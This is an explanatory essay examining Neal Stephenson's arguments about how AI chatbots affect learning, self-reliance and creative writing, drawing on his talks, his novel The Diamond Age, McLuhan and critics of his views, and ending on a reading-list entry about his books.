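# Neal Stephenson on what AI does to human thinking, writing and learning

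## What does Stephenson fear AI will do to people's minds?

Neal Stephenson is an American novelist with a degree in geography and physics and a large following among people who work with computers. His *Snow Crash* (1992) introduced the word "metaverse", and *The Diamond Age* (1995) is about an interactive book that tutors a young girl. In *Neal Stephenson's AI Predictions* (2024), the journalist Matteo Wong wrote that perhaps no writer had been more clairvoyant about the present technological age. In *From Animals to AI*, a reviewer for the Apple newsletter TidBITS recalls that a talk Stephenson gave in 2000 shaped much of his thinking about digital privacy. Stephenson attributes some of his reputation for foresight to kind readers. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels* (2024) that a science fiction novel contains many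 inventions, some of them rather vague, and that people forget the ones that never arrived.

When Stephenson criticises AI, he mostly means large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. He does not avoid AI himself. Ball, in *Interviewing Epic Games Founder/CEO Tim Sweeney and Author/Entrepreneur Neal Stephenson*, lists him as a co-founder of Whenere, an AI storytelling platform. His main essays on AI appear in *Graphomane*, his Substack newsletter, which he describes as mostly about the intersection of technology and art.

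Stephenson's complaints about AI have shifted from the quality of its output to its effect on the people who use it. In March 2023 he found the output dull, as reported in CoinDesk's *Neal Stephenson Says AI-Generated ChatGPT Is 'Simply Not Interesting'* (2023). By February 2024 he was more concerned with accuracy, and told Wong that a chatbot is "a statistics engine that creates sentences that sound accurate", which is a poor quality in a tutor. That October he complained to Cowen about confident wrong answers to sums, and said he knew of few people who asked an LLM to teach them anything. Seven months later, in New Zealand, he worried about what happens to the people who use AI, and he repeated the worry to a room of AI researchers in San Francisco in June 2025. In April 2026 he discussed Edward Gibbon's history of Rome's fall on a Free Press podcast episode, *Neal Stephenson on AI, Rome,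 and How Civilizations Decline* (2026), whose announced topics included the risks of AI. In July 2026 he was still writing about the trouble chatbots cause in schools.

### The New Zealand remarks

Stephenson posted *Remarks on AI from NZ* on 15 May 2025. It began as a ten-minute opening to a panel at a private event, where the organisers wanted big-picture ideas that would get people talking. He said he was not really qualified to make weighty pronouncements on the subject.

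Stephenson first says that chatbots let people with no training produce a text, a picture or even a film. He then corrects himself, saying that without chatbots those people would have had to learn to write, paint or direct. He doesn't object to AI as a whole. He compares chatbots to the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s, which were so spectacular that the public could overlook what else nuclear science had given it, such as X-rays and cancer treatment.

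Stephenson compares AIs to animals. He points out that humans have always lived among other intelligences, some of which depend on people or understand them, and some of which can kill them. He likens ChatGPT and similar systems to lapdogs, which are closely attuned to humans and make their lives easier. Other AIs may be more like sheepdogs, which do useful work that people cannot do, or like dragonflies, which probably do not know that people exist. A few may be dangerous. Humans have nonetheless kept a stable place in nature, where competition stops any one species from taking over, and he hopes that competition among AIs will have the same effect.

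Stephenson then turns to what he calls the main thing he currently worries about. He quotes the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan as writing that every augmentation is also an amputation, meaning that a tool which extends an ability also weakens the ability it replaces. Stephenson first heard the line about twenty years earlier from a computer scientist at Stanford, who was addressing expert colleagues. They understood the warning, and he supposes that they often thought of it when they took up a new labour-saving device. Now billions of people have suddenly acquired far stronger augmentations than McLuhan could have imagined. He says teachers all report that their students use ChatGPT for everything and learn nothing as a result.

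Stephenson turns to H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, in which the Eloi are the feeble, childlike people of a distant future, and the Morlocks live underground, keep the machinery running and come up at night to eat them. He fears AI will produce at least one generation of Eloi, "mental weaklings" who depend on technologies they do not understand and could never rebuild after a breakdown. He then turns his earlier joke around and asks who is really the lapdog in a world full of powerful AIs. He argues that humans must be "fit competitors" to keep their place, and that when the competition is over intelligence, they must limit their use of tempting tools. His immediate remedy is to have students handwrite supervised exams.

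The biology supports this conclusion rather weakly. Lapdogs would not last ten minutes in the wild, as Stephenson says, but they do not live in the wild, and being agreeable to humans has served them well. The difficulty is plainer in his other example, from the panel discussion, of the mites that live at the base of human eyelashes and eat dead skin. Their ancestors must once have lived independently. Now food comes to them, and neither mite nor human is normally aware of the other. He suggested that if AI turns out as its most fervent believers expect, people might end up the same way, thriving on scraps from machines infinitely smarter than they are.

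The mite's life is fine by the standard of natural selection. It would be a bad life for a person because the mite has no idea where its food comes from and no say in whether it keeps coming. So Stephenson seems to be defending independence more than fitness. Many readers will share that value, but he would need an argument other than competition to persuade someone who would happily be a well-fed mite.

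### Losing a skill and never having it

Stephenson's warning contains three separate predictions, and he runs them together. They concern different people and could easily come apart.

One fear is that adults will lose skills they already have, which is called deskilling. The word "amputation" suits it well, since the experts at Stanford had abilities to lose. Deskilling happens only if a chatbot replaces the practice that maintained a skill and the rest of a person's day provides too little practice to make up for it. An engineer who lets a chatbot draft her emails but argues with colleagues all afternoon may lose very little. Any loss also matters only if she will need the skill again. Stephenson may well be right, but he offers no evidence. The teachers he follows are talking about students, and his handwritten exams would not help anyone who has left school.

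His evidence bears instead on the prediction that the young will never acquire the skills. Amputation is the wrong metaphor for this, because they have not yet gained the skills they would lose. The prediction holds only if students are handing over the work, students used to learn by doing that work, and nothing else in their schooling makes up the difference. If so, the loss is probably worse than deskilling. A lapsed writer knows what good prose took and can practise again, whereas someone who never learned may be unable to tell whether the chatbot's draft is any good.

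In a comment beneath Stephenson's remarks, a lifelong programmer in their forties claims to be a hundred times more productive with AI agents, and thinks junior engineers gain less because they have less experience for the tool to multiply. This is one person's estimate of their own output. But if it is anywhere near right, the people who benefit most from AI are those who learned their trade before it arrived, and a student who skips the learning gives up more than students used to.

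The remaining prediction, that society will no longer be able to rebuild its own technology, doesn't follow from the other two. Hardly anyone today could build an oil refinery or a phone network from scratch, so what matters is whether enough specialists can. Millions of people could stop learning to write essays without putting the electricity supply at risk. Losing the skills of a few thousand engineers, however, might be serious even if everyone else stayed sharp. For the prediction to come true, the damage would have to reach the specialists, or schools would have to stop producing their successors. The technology would also have to fail so badly that neither written records nor the surviving machines could help with the repair. Stephenson doesn't argue for any of these conditions, and instead reaches his prediction through an analogy with the Eloi.

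Stephenson reads teachers' accounts online. In *Emerson, AI, and The Force* (2025), the published version of his San Francisco talk, he recommends the teachers' forum on Reddit because its members work in classrooms every day. By then he was saying that conventional education had "essentially stopped functioning", and he had found a laboratory study of essay-writers' brain activity to add to the teachers' reports. A year later, in *Writing by Hand is Good for your Brain*, he still mentions Reddit as a source and says that he is no expert on how the brain works.

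Teachers see what students hand in, so their many similar complaints are worth taking seriously. The complaints are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, since teachers with a grievance have more reason to post than those without one. Nor can machine-written homework establish that students "learn nothing", because it doesn't show what they know. In New Zealand, Stephenson called the harm "easy to measure" but gave no measurement.

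One reader of Stephenson's June talk was surprised that he seemed to assume schools before LLMs had taught people to think for themselves, and said that most never did. Another, who works with exceptional young people in science and technology, wrote that the self-taught can now reach the frontier of a field more easily than ever. If both are right, AI may be widening the gap between students who want to learn and those who don't, rather than turning a whole generation into Eloi.

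### What McLuhan actually wrote

Stephenson's quotation differs slightly from McLuhan's wording. The nearest sentence in McLuhan's best-known book, *Understanding Media* (1964), is in the chapter *The Gadget Lover*: "Any invention or technology is an extension or self-amputation of our physical bodies". McLuhan's "or" makes extension and self-amputation two names for a single event, while Stephenson describes a benefit that comes with a loss.

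McLuhan took the idea from the medical researchers Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas. By his account, they held that a body under too much stress protects itself by cutting off or isolating the part causing the trouble. McLuhan applied this to tools. As trade grew and loads got heavier, the strain on the foot became too great, and people moved its work from the body to the wheel. He thought this causes numbness, because the nervous system can bear so much amplification only by dulling perception. That is why he opens with Narcissus, who in his telling mistakes his reflection for another person rather than falling in love with himself. A similar worry about ChatGPT would be that its users stop noticing what it is doing to them, which is different from worrying that they can't write an essay.

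McLuhan came closer to Stephenson's version in a 1966 essay, where he wrote that every extension also "extinguishes a part of us" and suppresses a variety of human "perceptions and actions". His estate reprints the passage in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*. Later readers took his idea to mean what Stephenson means. *Alienation and autoamputation*, from Mars Hill Audio, quotes a passage that takes McLuhan's numbness to include weavers' loss of dexterity and feel for the fabric once the power loom arrived. That is a reasonable way to develop the idea, and the weavers are a fair example of deskilling.

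The advice to hold augmentations at arm's length is Stephenson's own, though, and McLuhan would not have given it. McLuhan's main theme was the extension of the nervous system in the electric age, and McLuhan (1964) told Robert Fulford in a letter that he did not say whether this was good or bad, because doing so would be "meaningless and arrogant".

### The Eloi in 1999 and in 2025

Stephenson had used the Eloi before, and more gently. His long 1999 essay *In the Beginning... Was the Command Line* is about why most people prefer computers with pictures and menus to ones that take typed commands. In the chapter *The Interface Culture*, he describes modern society as the reverse of Wells's. Wells's Eloi were an effete upper class whom the Morlocks supported. In Stephenson's version, the Morlocks are a book-reading minority who are in charge because they understand how things work. Everyone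 else is an Eloi, steeped from birth in the electronic media that Morlocks produce, and unwilling to make judgements.

He then retracts much of this, writing that the situation could be bad but doesn't have to be. People are too busy to understand everything in detail, he argues, and it is better to understand something dimly through an interface than not at all. People can also cross the boundary. He kept meeting construction workers, mechanics and taxi drivers who had hardly read anything until illness, jail or boredom made it necessary, and who then caught up quite quickly.

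By 2025 both consolations and the Morlocks have disappeared from Stephenson's argument. He does not say who keeps the machines running in a world of AI-raised Eloi. If human engineers do, then somebody still understands the technology and could presumably rebuild it, an arrangement he could accept in 1999. If the AIs maintain themselves, the outlook is much worse, and the question about the lapdog becomes a serious one. The change he can best defend concerns the porous boundary. His taxi drivers already knew how to read and could use that skill when they needed it, but a student who has handed every assignment to a chatbot may have no such skill to fall back on.

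The most common objection to Stephenson's 2025 view is that people have said all this before, and in 1999 he would have had some sympathy with it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned the inventor of writing that it would make learners forgetful. Reasonably Optimistic's *AI is getting smarter. But are we?* (2025) took up the more recent precedents of graphing calculators and Wikipedia, and asked whether AI would be more disruptive than either. Even McLuhan's work supports the objection. He held that writing helped to make introspection possible, so an extension can give people abilities that nobody had before.

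Stephenson can accept that writing weakened memory but was worth it, and still argue that AI is a worse trade because it takes over so much more. How much it takes over depends on the task. A graphing calculator draws the curve but leaves the student to decide which curve to draw and what it means, whereas a student can give a chatbot the whole assignment, including those decisions. Earlier tools are therefore strong evidence against a slogan about every augmentation, but much weaker evidence against a complaint about students who have stopped doing any of the work.

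## Can a machine teach self-reliance?

In *The Diamond Age*, Stephenson imagined a machine that could teach self-reliance. Lord Finkle-McGraw, a self-made magnate in a neo-Victorian society of the future, sent his children to the right schools and connected them to the right people, yet they grew up without the traits that had made him successful. He suspects this is because they never had to work hard or overcome obstacles. His granddaughter's parents are going to raise her the same way. He can't interfere openly, but nobody could object to an educational book, so he commissions one from an engineer, John Hackworth.

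Hackworth builds the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive book that adapts to its reader as she grows. Stephenson told Wong that the idea came from a mobile he hung over his baby's crib. The mobile came with cards showing very simple shapes, and parents were supposed to swap them for new ones as the child's eyesight developed. He wondered what would happen if someone extended that approach to every other kind of intellectual growth.

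Three girls get copies of the Primer. Two use it for a while and then lose interest. The third, Nell, is a poor child from an abusive home who receives a stolen copy and gains what Stephenson calls "close to superhuman abilities". Thirty years later, Stephenson was still happy that he had two of the girls lose interest, which he considered a realistic outcome. Something similar has since happened with a real AI tutor. Researchers offered Khanmigo, made by the education charity Khan Academy, to students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years, and the students largely ignored it, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Gave 12-Year-Olds Access to an AI Tutor*.

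In a scene that shows how the Primer teaches, Nell has to light a fire inside the story by striking a rock against a knife over a heap of wet logs. She keeps failing and ends up in tears. Then a spark lands in some dry grass, which starts to smoke. She experiments with grass, a gust of wind blows a few dry leaves towards her, and the leaf stems give her the idea of looking for twigs. Matuschak (2024), in *Exorcising us of the Primer*, points out that the Primer uses the spark and the wind as hints when it detects her frustration, but leaves her to work out what they mean.

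### Answers from humans who love them

The Primer generates its own story, but a human actor, or "ractor", reads it aloud remotely. Nell's ractor, Miranda, becomes devoted to her. Ractors are scarce, which makes the Primer a luxury. Later in the novel, a man gets hold of the Primer's source code and wants to mass-produce the book. Stephenson explained to Wong that there isn't enough money or enough actors in the world to voice all those copies, so the man uses automatically generated voices. The girls who grow up with these copies become the Mouse Army, which follows Nell.

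Some readers find a political message here. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Kids need to get answers from humans who love them* (2024) compared the novel to technology executives wanting a human education for their own children and a well-trained workforce from everyone else's. Stephenson's own explanation to Wong was about cost.

Stephenson had already given a blunter answer on Reddit in about 2012, when a user who wanted to build a real Primer asked him what was important to get right. He replied, "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them." Willison (2024) shared the exchange in *A tip from Neal Stephenson*, when many people in AI were taking inspiration from the Primer.

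It isn't clear that even Nell's Primer passes this test. Miranda loves Nell, but Matuschak notes that Miranda reads from a script and can't see Nell's responses. He concludes that the voice hardly matters, because software is directing the relationship either way. The plot doesn't settle the question, because Nell has Miranda's love but also a harder life than the two girls who gave up and much less to distract her from a book. Any of these could explain her success.

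Stephenson has since become less optimistic than the novel. He told Wong, and later his San Francisco audience, that he had shared the techno-utopianism of the mid-1990s, when many people assumed that putting the world's knowledge online would release vast human potential. He says it did to some degree, but many people would rather watch TikTok. When Cowen suggested that LLMs were now close to being the Primer, since they can explain almost anything and set and grade quizzes, Stephenson replied that this was only one element of the Primer and that another was the special relationship between the learner and the book. He thought somebody would have to package the technology as an object that a child could pick up and open at the page she needed that day.

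The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AI's great brain robbery*, takes the opposite view, writing that such a primer "now exists in multiple, competing forms" for anyone with an internet connection. The Tennessee students' experience supports Stephenson, because they had the tutor but seem to have lacked a reason to use it.

### What the Primer leaves out

Matuschak, who researches learning technology, says most people in his field would answer "building the Primer" if asked what they dreamed of achieving. He would have given the same answer fifteen years earlier. He still admires how the Primer immerses Nell in a subject and responds to her curiosity, but he now thinks its basic design is wrong.

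Matuschak's most serious objection is to the Primer's control over Nell. The Primer has goals for her that it never reveals. It lets her follow her curiosity in side quests, but she doesn't choose the main subjects. Matuschak considers this manipulation immoral. He also thinks it defeats the purpose of the commission, because Finkle-McGraw wanted an independent thinker and Nell spends her whole intellectual life on what the Primer puts in front of her. He argues that someone who has only ever solved well-defined problems is unlikely to start posing interesting ones.

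A parent and educator in the MetaFilter discussion replied that he was applying an adult concept to children, since very little education happens without somebody manipulating rewards and challenges. That is fair for a six-year-old, but a good parent gradually stops choosing what a child works on, and the Primer never does. It only withdraws its help with particular skills. For example, it reads aloud to Nell at first, then helps her sound out unfamiliar words, and finally leaves her to read alone.

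Matuschak's other complaints are more practical. The best games that teach something are what remained after a long search for what is fun, so there is no reason to expect a good game for every subject. An educational game also has to compete with games designed purely for enjoyment, and the Primer holds Nell's attention only because her life contains so little else. Learning by discovery is also limited, because people straining to solve a problem may have no mental capacity left to learn from it. He would rather build tools that help people work with others on projects they already care about.

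He also praises the Primer for letting Nell struggle without ever letting her fail, but a year later Stephenson argued that failure was the whole point.

### From Emerson to grit

Stephenson's *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, published on 3 July 2025, starts with the problem that schools judge students by homework and tests, and a chatbot can now do much of that work for them. Stephenson says students are using it this way "on a massive scale". *Public University Boards and Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd, 2026) quotes an August 2025 survey in which *Inside Higher Ed* asked 1,047 American college students about the previous academic year. About 85% had used generative AI for schoolwork, and about a quarter admitted that their main use was having it complete assignments for them. That is a serious problem for anyone who grades essays, but it is far from meaning that education has stopped functioning.

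Stephenson considers a plan by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for an AI "study buddy" at universities. He says that such a system, if it worked, would paradoxically make students rely on AI less, and that if it made them rely on AI more, it would only be training them to be of service to AIs. So he looked for advice on self-reliance and reread "Self-Reliance," an essay by the nineteenth-century American philosopher Ralph Waldo Emerson that he had loved in his twenties.

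Stephenson found no help in Emerson's "Self-Reliance", which urges readers to trust their own insights even when these go against conventional wisdom. He points out that Emerson had attended Boston Latin School and Harvard, travelled in Europe and spent time with Wordsworth and Coleridge. An idea that occurred to Emerson was therefore probably a good one, and his readers were likely to be well educated too. For people who know less and think less systematically, Stephenson says, the same advice is "rubbish". He compares it to the moment in *Star Wars* when Luke Skywalker switches off his targeting computer and trusts the Force. Stephenson had tried the method himself, and spent a couple of years on what he calls by far the worst novel he has ever written.

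Stephenson's own answer goes back to Finkle-McGraw, who failed to pass on his conviction that one has a fighting chance against whatever obstacles come up. This is a stance rather than knowledge or skill, and people acquire it by trying difficult things and sometimes failing, ideally with good mentors and with friends in the same position. AI gets in the way because it solves the problem, so the user never has to recover from a failure. Its makers treat failure as a malfunction, and they raise money by showing that their products can solve problems. Stephenson sees no reason in principle why they couldn't build AI to make students more self-reliant instead.

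The two halves of the talk are in some tension, because Stephenson faults Emerson for recommending confidence to people without the knowledge to justify it, then says that a kind of confidence is the essential thing to learn. The two positions are compatible if failure keeps testing that confidence. The young novelist trusting his inner voice could go on for two years before anything corrected him, but a student who keeps attempting hard problems soon finds out which of her ideas are good, so her confidence can grow with her ability. In that case, nobody can teach this confidence separately from a subject such as mathematics, history or carpentry, and knowledge matters more than Stephenson's conclusion suggests.

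### Does AI have to remove the struggle?

EdSurge's *Two Students, Two Questions They Wouldn't Let Go* (2026) features Melinda Medina, who has taught English and special education in Brooklyn for over a decade. She knows what it sounds like when a student is struggling with a text, and a student who had used ChatGPT had skipped the struggle. That matters more to her than plagiarism ever did.

That student only had to complete the assignment, so once the chatbot had done it, there was nothing left to fail at. A teenager who uses the same chatbot to build a game can still fail. Even if the code works the first time, she may have to find out why none of her friends want to play. Stephenson overlooks people like her when he scorns "prompt engineers." His scorn is also hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint that chatbots confidently give wrong answers, because anyone relying on such a tool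 would have plenty of failures to deal with. As chatbots get better at schoolwork, that complaint weakens, while his concern that students don't experience failure becomes more serious.

The fire scene shows that help doesn't have to mean a finished answer. Nell fails repeatedly, and the Primer only makes sure that she eventually succeeds. This is close to what Stephenson wants from mentors and friends, except that the Primer also controls the wind. Nell comes to trust that she can handle anything in the book, and she is right because the book makes sure of it. A real fire may not light however long she tries. Someone who has learned only from a machine that guarantees eventual success may be less prepared for that than Stephenson's "fighting chance" requires.

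It is also doubtful that schools taught self-reliance before AI. One reader raised this objection to the talk, and Stephenson's novel supports it. Finkle-McGraw's children went to the right schools and had no chatbots to do their homework, but they still turned out a disappointment. Another reader, the parent of teenagers, saw AI as the latest step in a trend that began with social media and continued with remote learning in the pandemic. Finkle-McGraw may also be wrong about what made him. He overcame obstacles and succeeded, but his example leaves out people who met the same obstacles and gave up. Stephenson acknowledges that Finkle-McGraw also had a stable family and a decent education.

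Stephenson needs only a more modest claim. Most schools made students attempt some difficult tasks, if only because copying from a classmate was inconvenient and didn't always work. Chatbots have made many of those attempts optional. That could do real harm even if the old system made only a minority of students self-reliant.

### Exams, cloisters and study modes

Stephenson has kept returning to education since then. In a December 2025 Washington Post podcast interview, *The sci-fi writer who predicted the future* (McArdle, 2025), he discussed topics including whether AI is good for kids and how to fix education.

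In his San Francisco talk, Stephenson returns to the handwritten exams he had proposed in New Zealand. He calls them the only fair way left to find out what a student has learned. But he says even they are impractical, because many students never really learned to write by hand and the extra work would fall on teachers who are already stressed and underpaid.

Exams also address his problem of measurement better than his problem of self-reliance. A student gets one attempt, alone, and is penalised for failing, which is nearly the reverse of trying hard things among friends until something works. The benefit to self-reliance is indirect, since a student who knows she will have to write unaided in May has a reason to practise in March.

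Boyd describes a method that comes closer to what Stephenson wants. Lily Abadal, a philosopher at the University of South Florida, replaces the take-home essay with a 40-page workbook. Over several weeks, students use it to research, map an argument, draft, review one another's work and revise. They have time to make mistakes and correct them. However, this takes up class time that the teacher could have used for other things.

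Ferguson's proposal is much more ambitious. Stephenson found it on Substack and recommended it in his talk. Ferguson divides a student's life between a "Cloister", with books, teachers and no electronics, and a "Starship", where students can use everything that AI and the internet offer. The headmaster Jason Fletcher writes in *Letter to the Editor in The Times* that students would spend about seven hours a day in the Cloister, reading and discussing printed books, writing essays and problem sets by hand, and taking written and oral exams. Ferguson would ban wearable and even implanted devices there. He believes that only people trained in this seclusion will be able to use AI well. Stephenson thought the general plan would work if somebody could implement it.

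Fletcher, who has run a screen-free school in Cambridge since 2007, supports the idea but asks where Ferguson will find students who can cope with it if schools have already made them dependent on screens. Ferguson would have universities select for that ability at admission. This would protect the Cloister but weaken the case for it, because a university that admits only disciplined students can't take much credit for their discipline. The same caution applies to Fletcher's own evidence. His pupils earn one of the top three grades in 74% of their GCSEs, the exams English students take at about sixteen, but parents who seek out a screen-free school are not a random sample.

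Boyd's version avoids the admissions problem by putting everyone in the Cloister for part of their degree. He wants public universities to keep AI out of the core curriculum that all students take, and to teach those courses in seminars of no more than 18 people with no digital technology. Other courses could set their own rules. His best argument is about fairness. In the survey, 97% of students wanted their institutions to act to protect academic integrity, and he suggests that they don't want to feel like "saps" for doing work that their classmates hand to a machine. Personal determination can't solve that problem, because these students need a rule that also binds their classmates.

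AI companies have tried to fix the problem inside the chatbot. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, a few weeks after Stephenson's talk, and Google and Anthropic offer similar settings. In these modes the chatbot uses questions and hints to guide the student to the answer instead of giving it outright, much as the Primer does with the spark and the wind. This shows that Stephenson was right that nothing in principle prevents a chatbot from teaching this way. The weakness is that the student can turn the mode off, whereas Nell couldn't switch to a Primer that would light the fire for her.

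Stephenson's novels contain earlier versions of this restraint. In *Anathem* (2008), scholars live in walled communities similar to Ferguson's Cloister, cut off from most outside technology. *Seveneves* (2015) uses the word "Amistics", after the Amish, for a culture's choices about which technologies to use. Stephenson mentions neither book in the San Francisco talk, and leaves readers to connect them with AI. He also makes such choices himself. *When Technology Outruns Its Institutions* (Rose, 2026) introduces a conversation from that October about who gets to shape technology and what work Stephenson prefers not to outsource.

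American schools began making similar choices on a large scale in 2026. *Natasha Singer Details Tech's Grip on Public Schools* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions moratoriums on AI in New York and Los Angeles classrooms. According to Education Week's September 2026 article *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, while New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools. Starting with the youngest makes sense if the main danger is that children never acquire a skill. But a classroom ban can't stop students from having a chatbot do their homework, so teachers will still have to watch students work to know what they can do. New York's ban also leaves out high schools, where students who have learned to write may first be tempted to stop writing for themselves.

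## Why does he think people should do their own writing?

Outside school, too, Stephenson thinks it matters whether a person did the writing. In his view, a book interests us because somebody made the choices in it. He also finds that the labour of writing improves his work, so he still writes his novels with a fountain pen.

### Thousands of small choices

In a March 2023 interview with CoinDesk, Stephenson said that someone who looks at a painting or reads a book is having "a kind of communion with the artist", who made thousands of tiny decisions in creating it. He had no interest in decisions that came from an algorithm, and preferred to support the many writers he knew who were working hard on something original. *ChatGPT 'Not Interesting' for creative works* (BillK, 2023), a mailing list post, reproduces the main passages of the interview.

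Eleven months later, Wong asked whether he still found the output of generative AI "hollow and uninteresting", as he had told the Financial Times. Stephenson said he had probably been thinking of image generators. He objected that they profit from the uncredited work of thousands of artists, and that early enthusiasts had put huge volumes of pictures online. He also said the pictures lacked the editorial judgment that a painter uses with every stroke. These microdecisions, as he came to call them, don't guarantee a good painting, but he thinks even a bad one has something in it that a generated picture doesn't.

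He developed the idea in a Graphomane post, *Idea having is not art*, about two weeks before he spoke to Cowen in October 2024. Published novelists, he writes, often meet people who have an idea for a book and propose that the novelist write it and they split the proceeds. These "idea havers" don't understand that the creative work lies in the microdecisions, without which the idea might as well not exist. Someone could have told Leonardo da Vinci to paint a woman sitting in a chair and smiling enigmatically, but the suggestion would have been worthless compared with the painting. A person who types a prompt into a chatbot is in much the same position as the idea haver, except that they don't have to split the proceeds.

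The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a similar argument that August. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Chiang estimates that writing a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices. Someone who writes a hundred-word prompt makes only about a hundred of them, and the AI has to fill in the rest.

Boucher replied that Stephenson's remark about painting makes sense only for a single output viewed on its own. People who make art with AI may treat each output as material for a larger work, which should count under Chiang's argument about choices. A writer who generates fifty versions of a scene, keeps two paragraphs and rewrites them has made far more choices than someone who accepts the first draft, though they are mostly an editor's choices. Artists have also delegated work to other people. Andy Warhol's assistants made many of his prints, and Stephenson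 himself supplies ideas for collaborators to develop in a fictional world called Artefact because he has no time to write a whole novel set there.

Stephenson can answer the examples of Warhol and Artefact more easily than Boucher's. In those cases other people made the decisions that the artist didn't, so the audience still connects with a person. The number of choices can't be what matters, because an LLM also builds a novel from thousands of small selections, one fragment of a word after another. On Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, Stephenson said that the interest comes from a human connection, whether with a living writer or with a sculptor who died 2,500 years ago. If so, a novel written with a lot of help from AI offers less of that connection than one written alone, but it still offers some. His case is therefore much weaker against Boucher's artist than against someone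 who types one prompt and calls the result a novel.

### Infinite supply and the reader who doesn't know

Stephenson gave Cowen another reason to expect little demand for AI novels. Anyone who can generate one book can generate a million more by running a short program. He said that with an infinite supply, the value drops to zero, and people won't care about a generated novel even if it reads pretty well.

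That is a good argument about price, since nobody can charge much for something the customer could make at home for almost nothing. It is a weaker argument about whether people will want to read generated novels. There are already far more human novels than anyone can read, and Stephenson mentioned in the same conversation that he had too many unread ones on his own shelf. Readers are short of time, and they will read a generated novel if it is the best thing to hand. The argument works only if the million novels are interchangeable, so that none is worth seeking out. Stephenson would presumably say they are, because nobody made the decisions in any of them, but then his case depends entirely on the communion argument. The supply argument is more worrying for new novelists, whose books will be harder to find among the generated ones even if nobody wants to read those.

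Cowen had started this exchange by asking when a human and an AI would together write a novel as good as a talented human's, with the AI doing a fair amount of the writing. Stephenson thought something close to that had probably happened already. When he said people wouldn't be interested, Cowen objected that they might not know an AI had written it. Stephenson called this an interesting thought experiment and said somebody would have to lie about the author and perhaps create a fake fan club. He guessed it was possible, but said he personally wasn't interested.

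Stephenson concedes a lot in this reply, because he had predicted what other people would want and, when pressed, appealed to his own taste instead. The deception would also take less effort than he supposed, since an author who lets an AI write half her novel only has to put her name on the cover and not mention the AI. In February 2026, Stephenson had to warn his readers that somebody was sending out "AI slop" from an email address with his name in it.

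A blind comparison of human and AI fiction couldn't show whether Stephenson is right, because his prediction is about readers who know what they are reading. If readers unknowingly preferred the AI's stories, he could answer that they enjoyed what they thought was contact with a person, as someone might enjoy forged letters from a friend. If they preferred the human stories, the reason might just be better prose, and AI prose may improve. A fairer test would be to give two groups the same story, tell only one of them that an AI wrote it, and see which group wants to read another by the same author. Stephenson ought to expect a large difference. But even a large difference wouldn't answer Cowen's point about readers who never find out and may feel just as close to an author who doesn't exist.

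### Keeping a sentence in the buffer

Stephenson's reasons for writing by hand concern the writer, so they hold even if readers can't tell the difference. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he types almost as fast as he thinks of the words, which he doesn't consider an advantage. He would rather hold each sentence "in the buffer" briefly, because it is easy to improve or discard while it is only in his head. Once it is on the screen it takes on "a kind of permanence", even though he could still edit it. He believes his first drafts are better in longhand. He also finds it quicker to revise on paper, where he can draw a box around a paragraph and put a big X through it.

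In his July 2026 post on handwriting, Stephenson describes a different benefit, which is that people writing by hand continually solve small problems, such as how to space words, how to join letters and when to cross a t. They do this with movements of the whole arm while also working out what to say. Stephenson started writing his books by hand about twenty-five years ago. The manuscript of his Baroque Cycle, a series of historical novels, made a stack 42 inches high. The one exception since then is *The Rise and Fall of D.O.D.O.*, which he and Nicole Galland wrote by emailing Word files to each other.

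The post is mostly practical advice. He recommends joined-up writing and a pen that needs very little pressure, and says he has never had writer's cramp as an adult. He advises against a stylus on glass, because the hand relies on a little friction. He compares this to a footballer who has learned how far a ball rolls on grass and would lose control of it on a giant air hockey table. People needn't write whole novels to benefit, and he suggests shopping lists, meeting notes and good lines copied out of books. He thinks people remember anything that has their attention for longer if they write it down.

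His point about the buffer is the more convincing of the two because it explains how the sentence gets better. Anyone who has reluctantly deleted a paragraph will also recognise the permanence he describes. But the buffer point is an argument for writing slowly, and a slow typist might get the same benefit. The small problems are about forming letters rather than ideas, and it isn't obvious why solving them should help with an argument. The research that prompted his post, on how much of the brain handwriting uses, would have to show that it does. For a student who never learned to write comfortably by hand, these problems may well get in the way.

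The buffer also suggests an objection to chatbots that Stephenson doesn't spell out. People who type too fast have at least thought of each sentence before it appears, but people who ask a chatbot for a paragraph see finished sentences they never thought of, which look even more permanent than a typed draft. By his reasoning, it would be better to write first and use the AI afterwards. One of his readers mentioned a harmless way to do that, which is to have an LLM transcribe handwriting. LLMs had only that year become good enough to transcribe the reader's handwriting accurately, at least for records of chess games. A novelist could use one to type up a manuscript without giving up any microdecisions.

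### What he leaves to machines

Stephenson discussed with Rose the work he prefers not to outsource. Judging by his habits, this includes writing fiction. He is happy to use AI elsewhere. He told Wong that in about early 2023 he had worked with a start-up that makes AI characters for video games. He found the work "rewarding and fascinating" because of the LLM's hallucinations, the false or invented things it produces. He could see new patterns emerging from the mix of source material. Hallucinations are a defect in most other uses, and he gave the example of lawyers whose ChatGPT documents cited cases that never existed. In October 2024 he told Cowen that he was working on another project with LLMs and found them very promising. According to Graphomane's description, he has a financial interest in some of the projects he writes about there.

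An LLM is practical for a game character because a player can say anything to it, and no writer could prepare every reply. But the replies are algorithmic output in unlimited supply, which Stephenson says nobody will want. He was fascinated by them at about the time he told CoinDesk that such output was simply not interesting. Perhaps the human interest comes from the player's choices, or from the people who designed the character and its world. Either explanation would make sense of his work, but it would also help Boucher, since it would mean that generated text can be interesting when people have built something around it.

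### The books that "literally stop mid-sentence"

In 2025, a suspicious piece of text about Stephenson appeared in *You can just read 25 sci-fi books*, a mostly science fiction reading list published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The entry praises five of his novels as thought-provoking and funny, but says most of them "don't have endings (they literally stop mid-sentence)". It also misspells his name.

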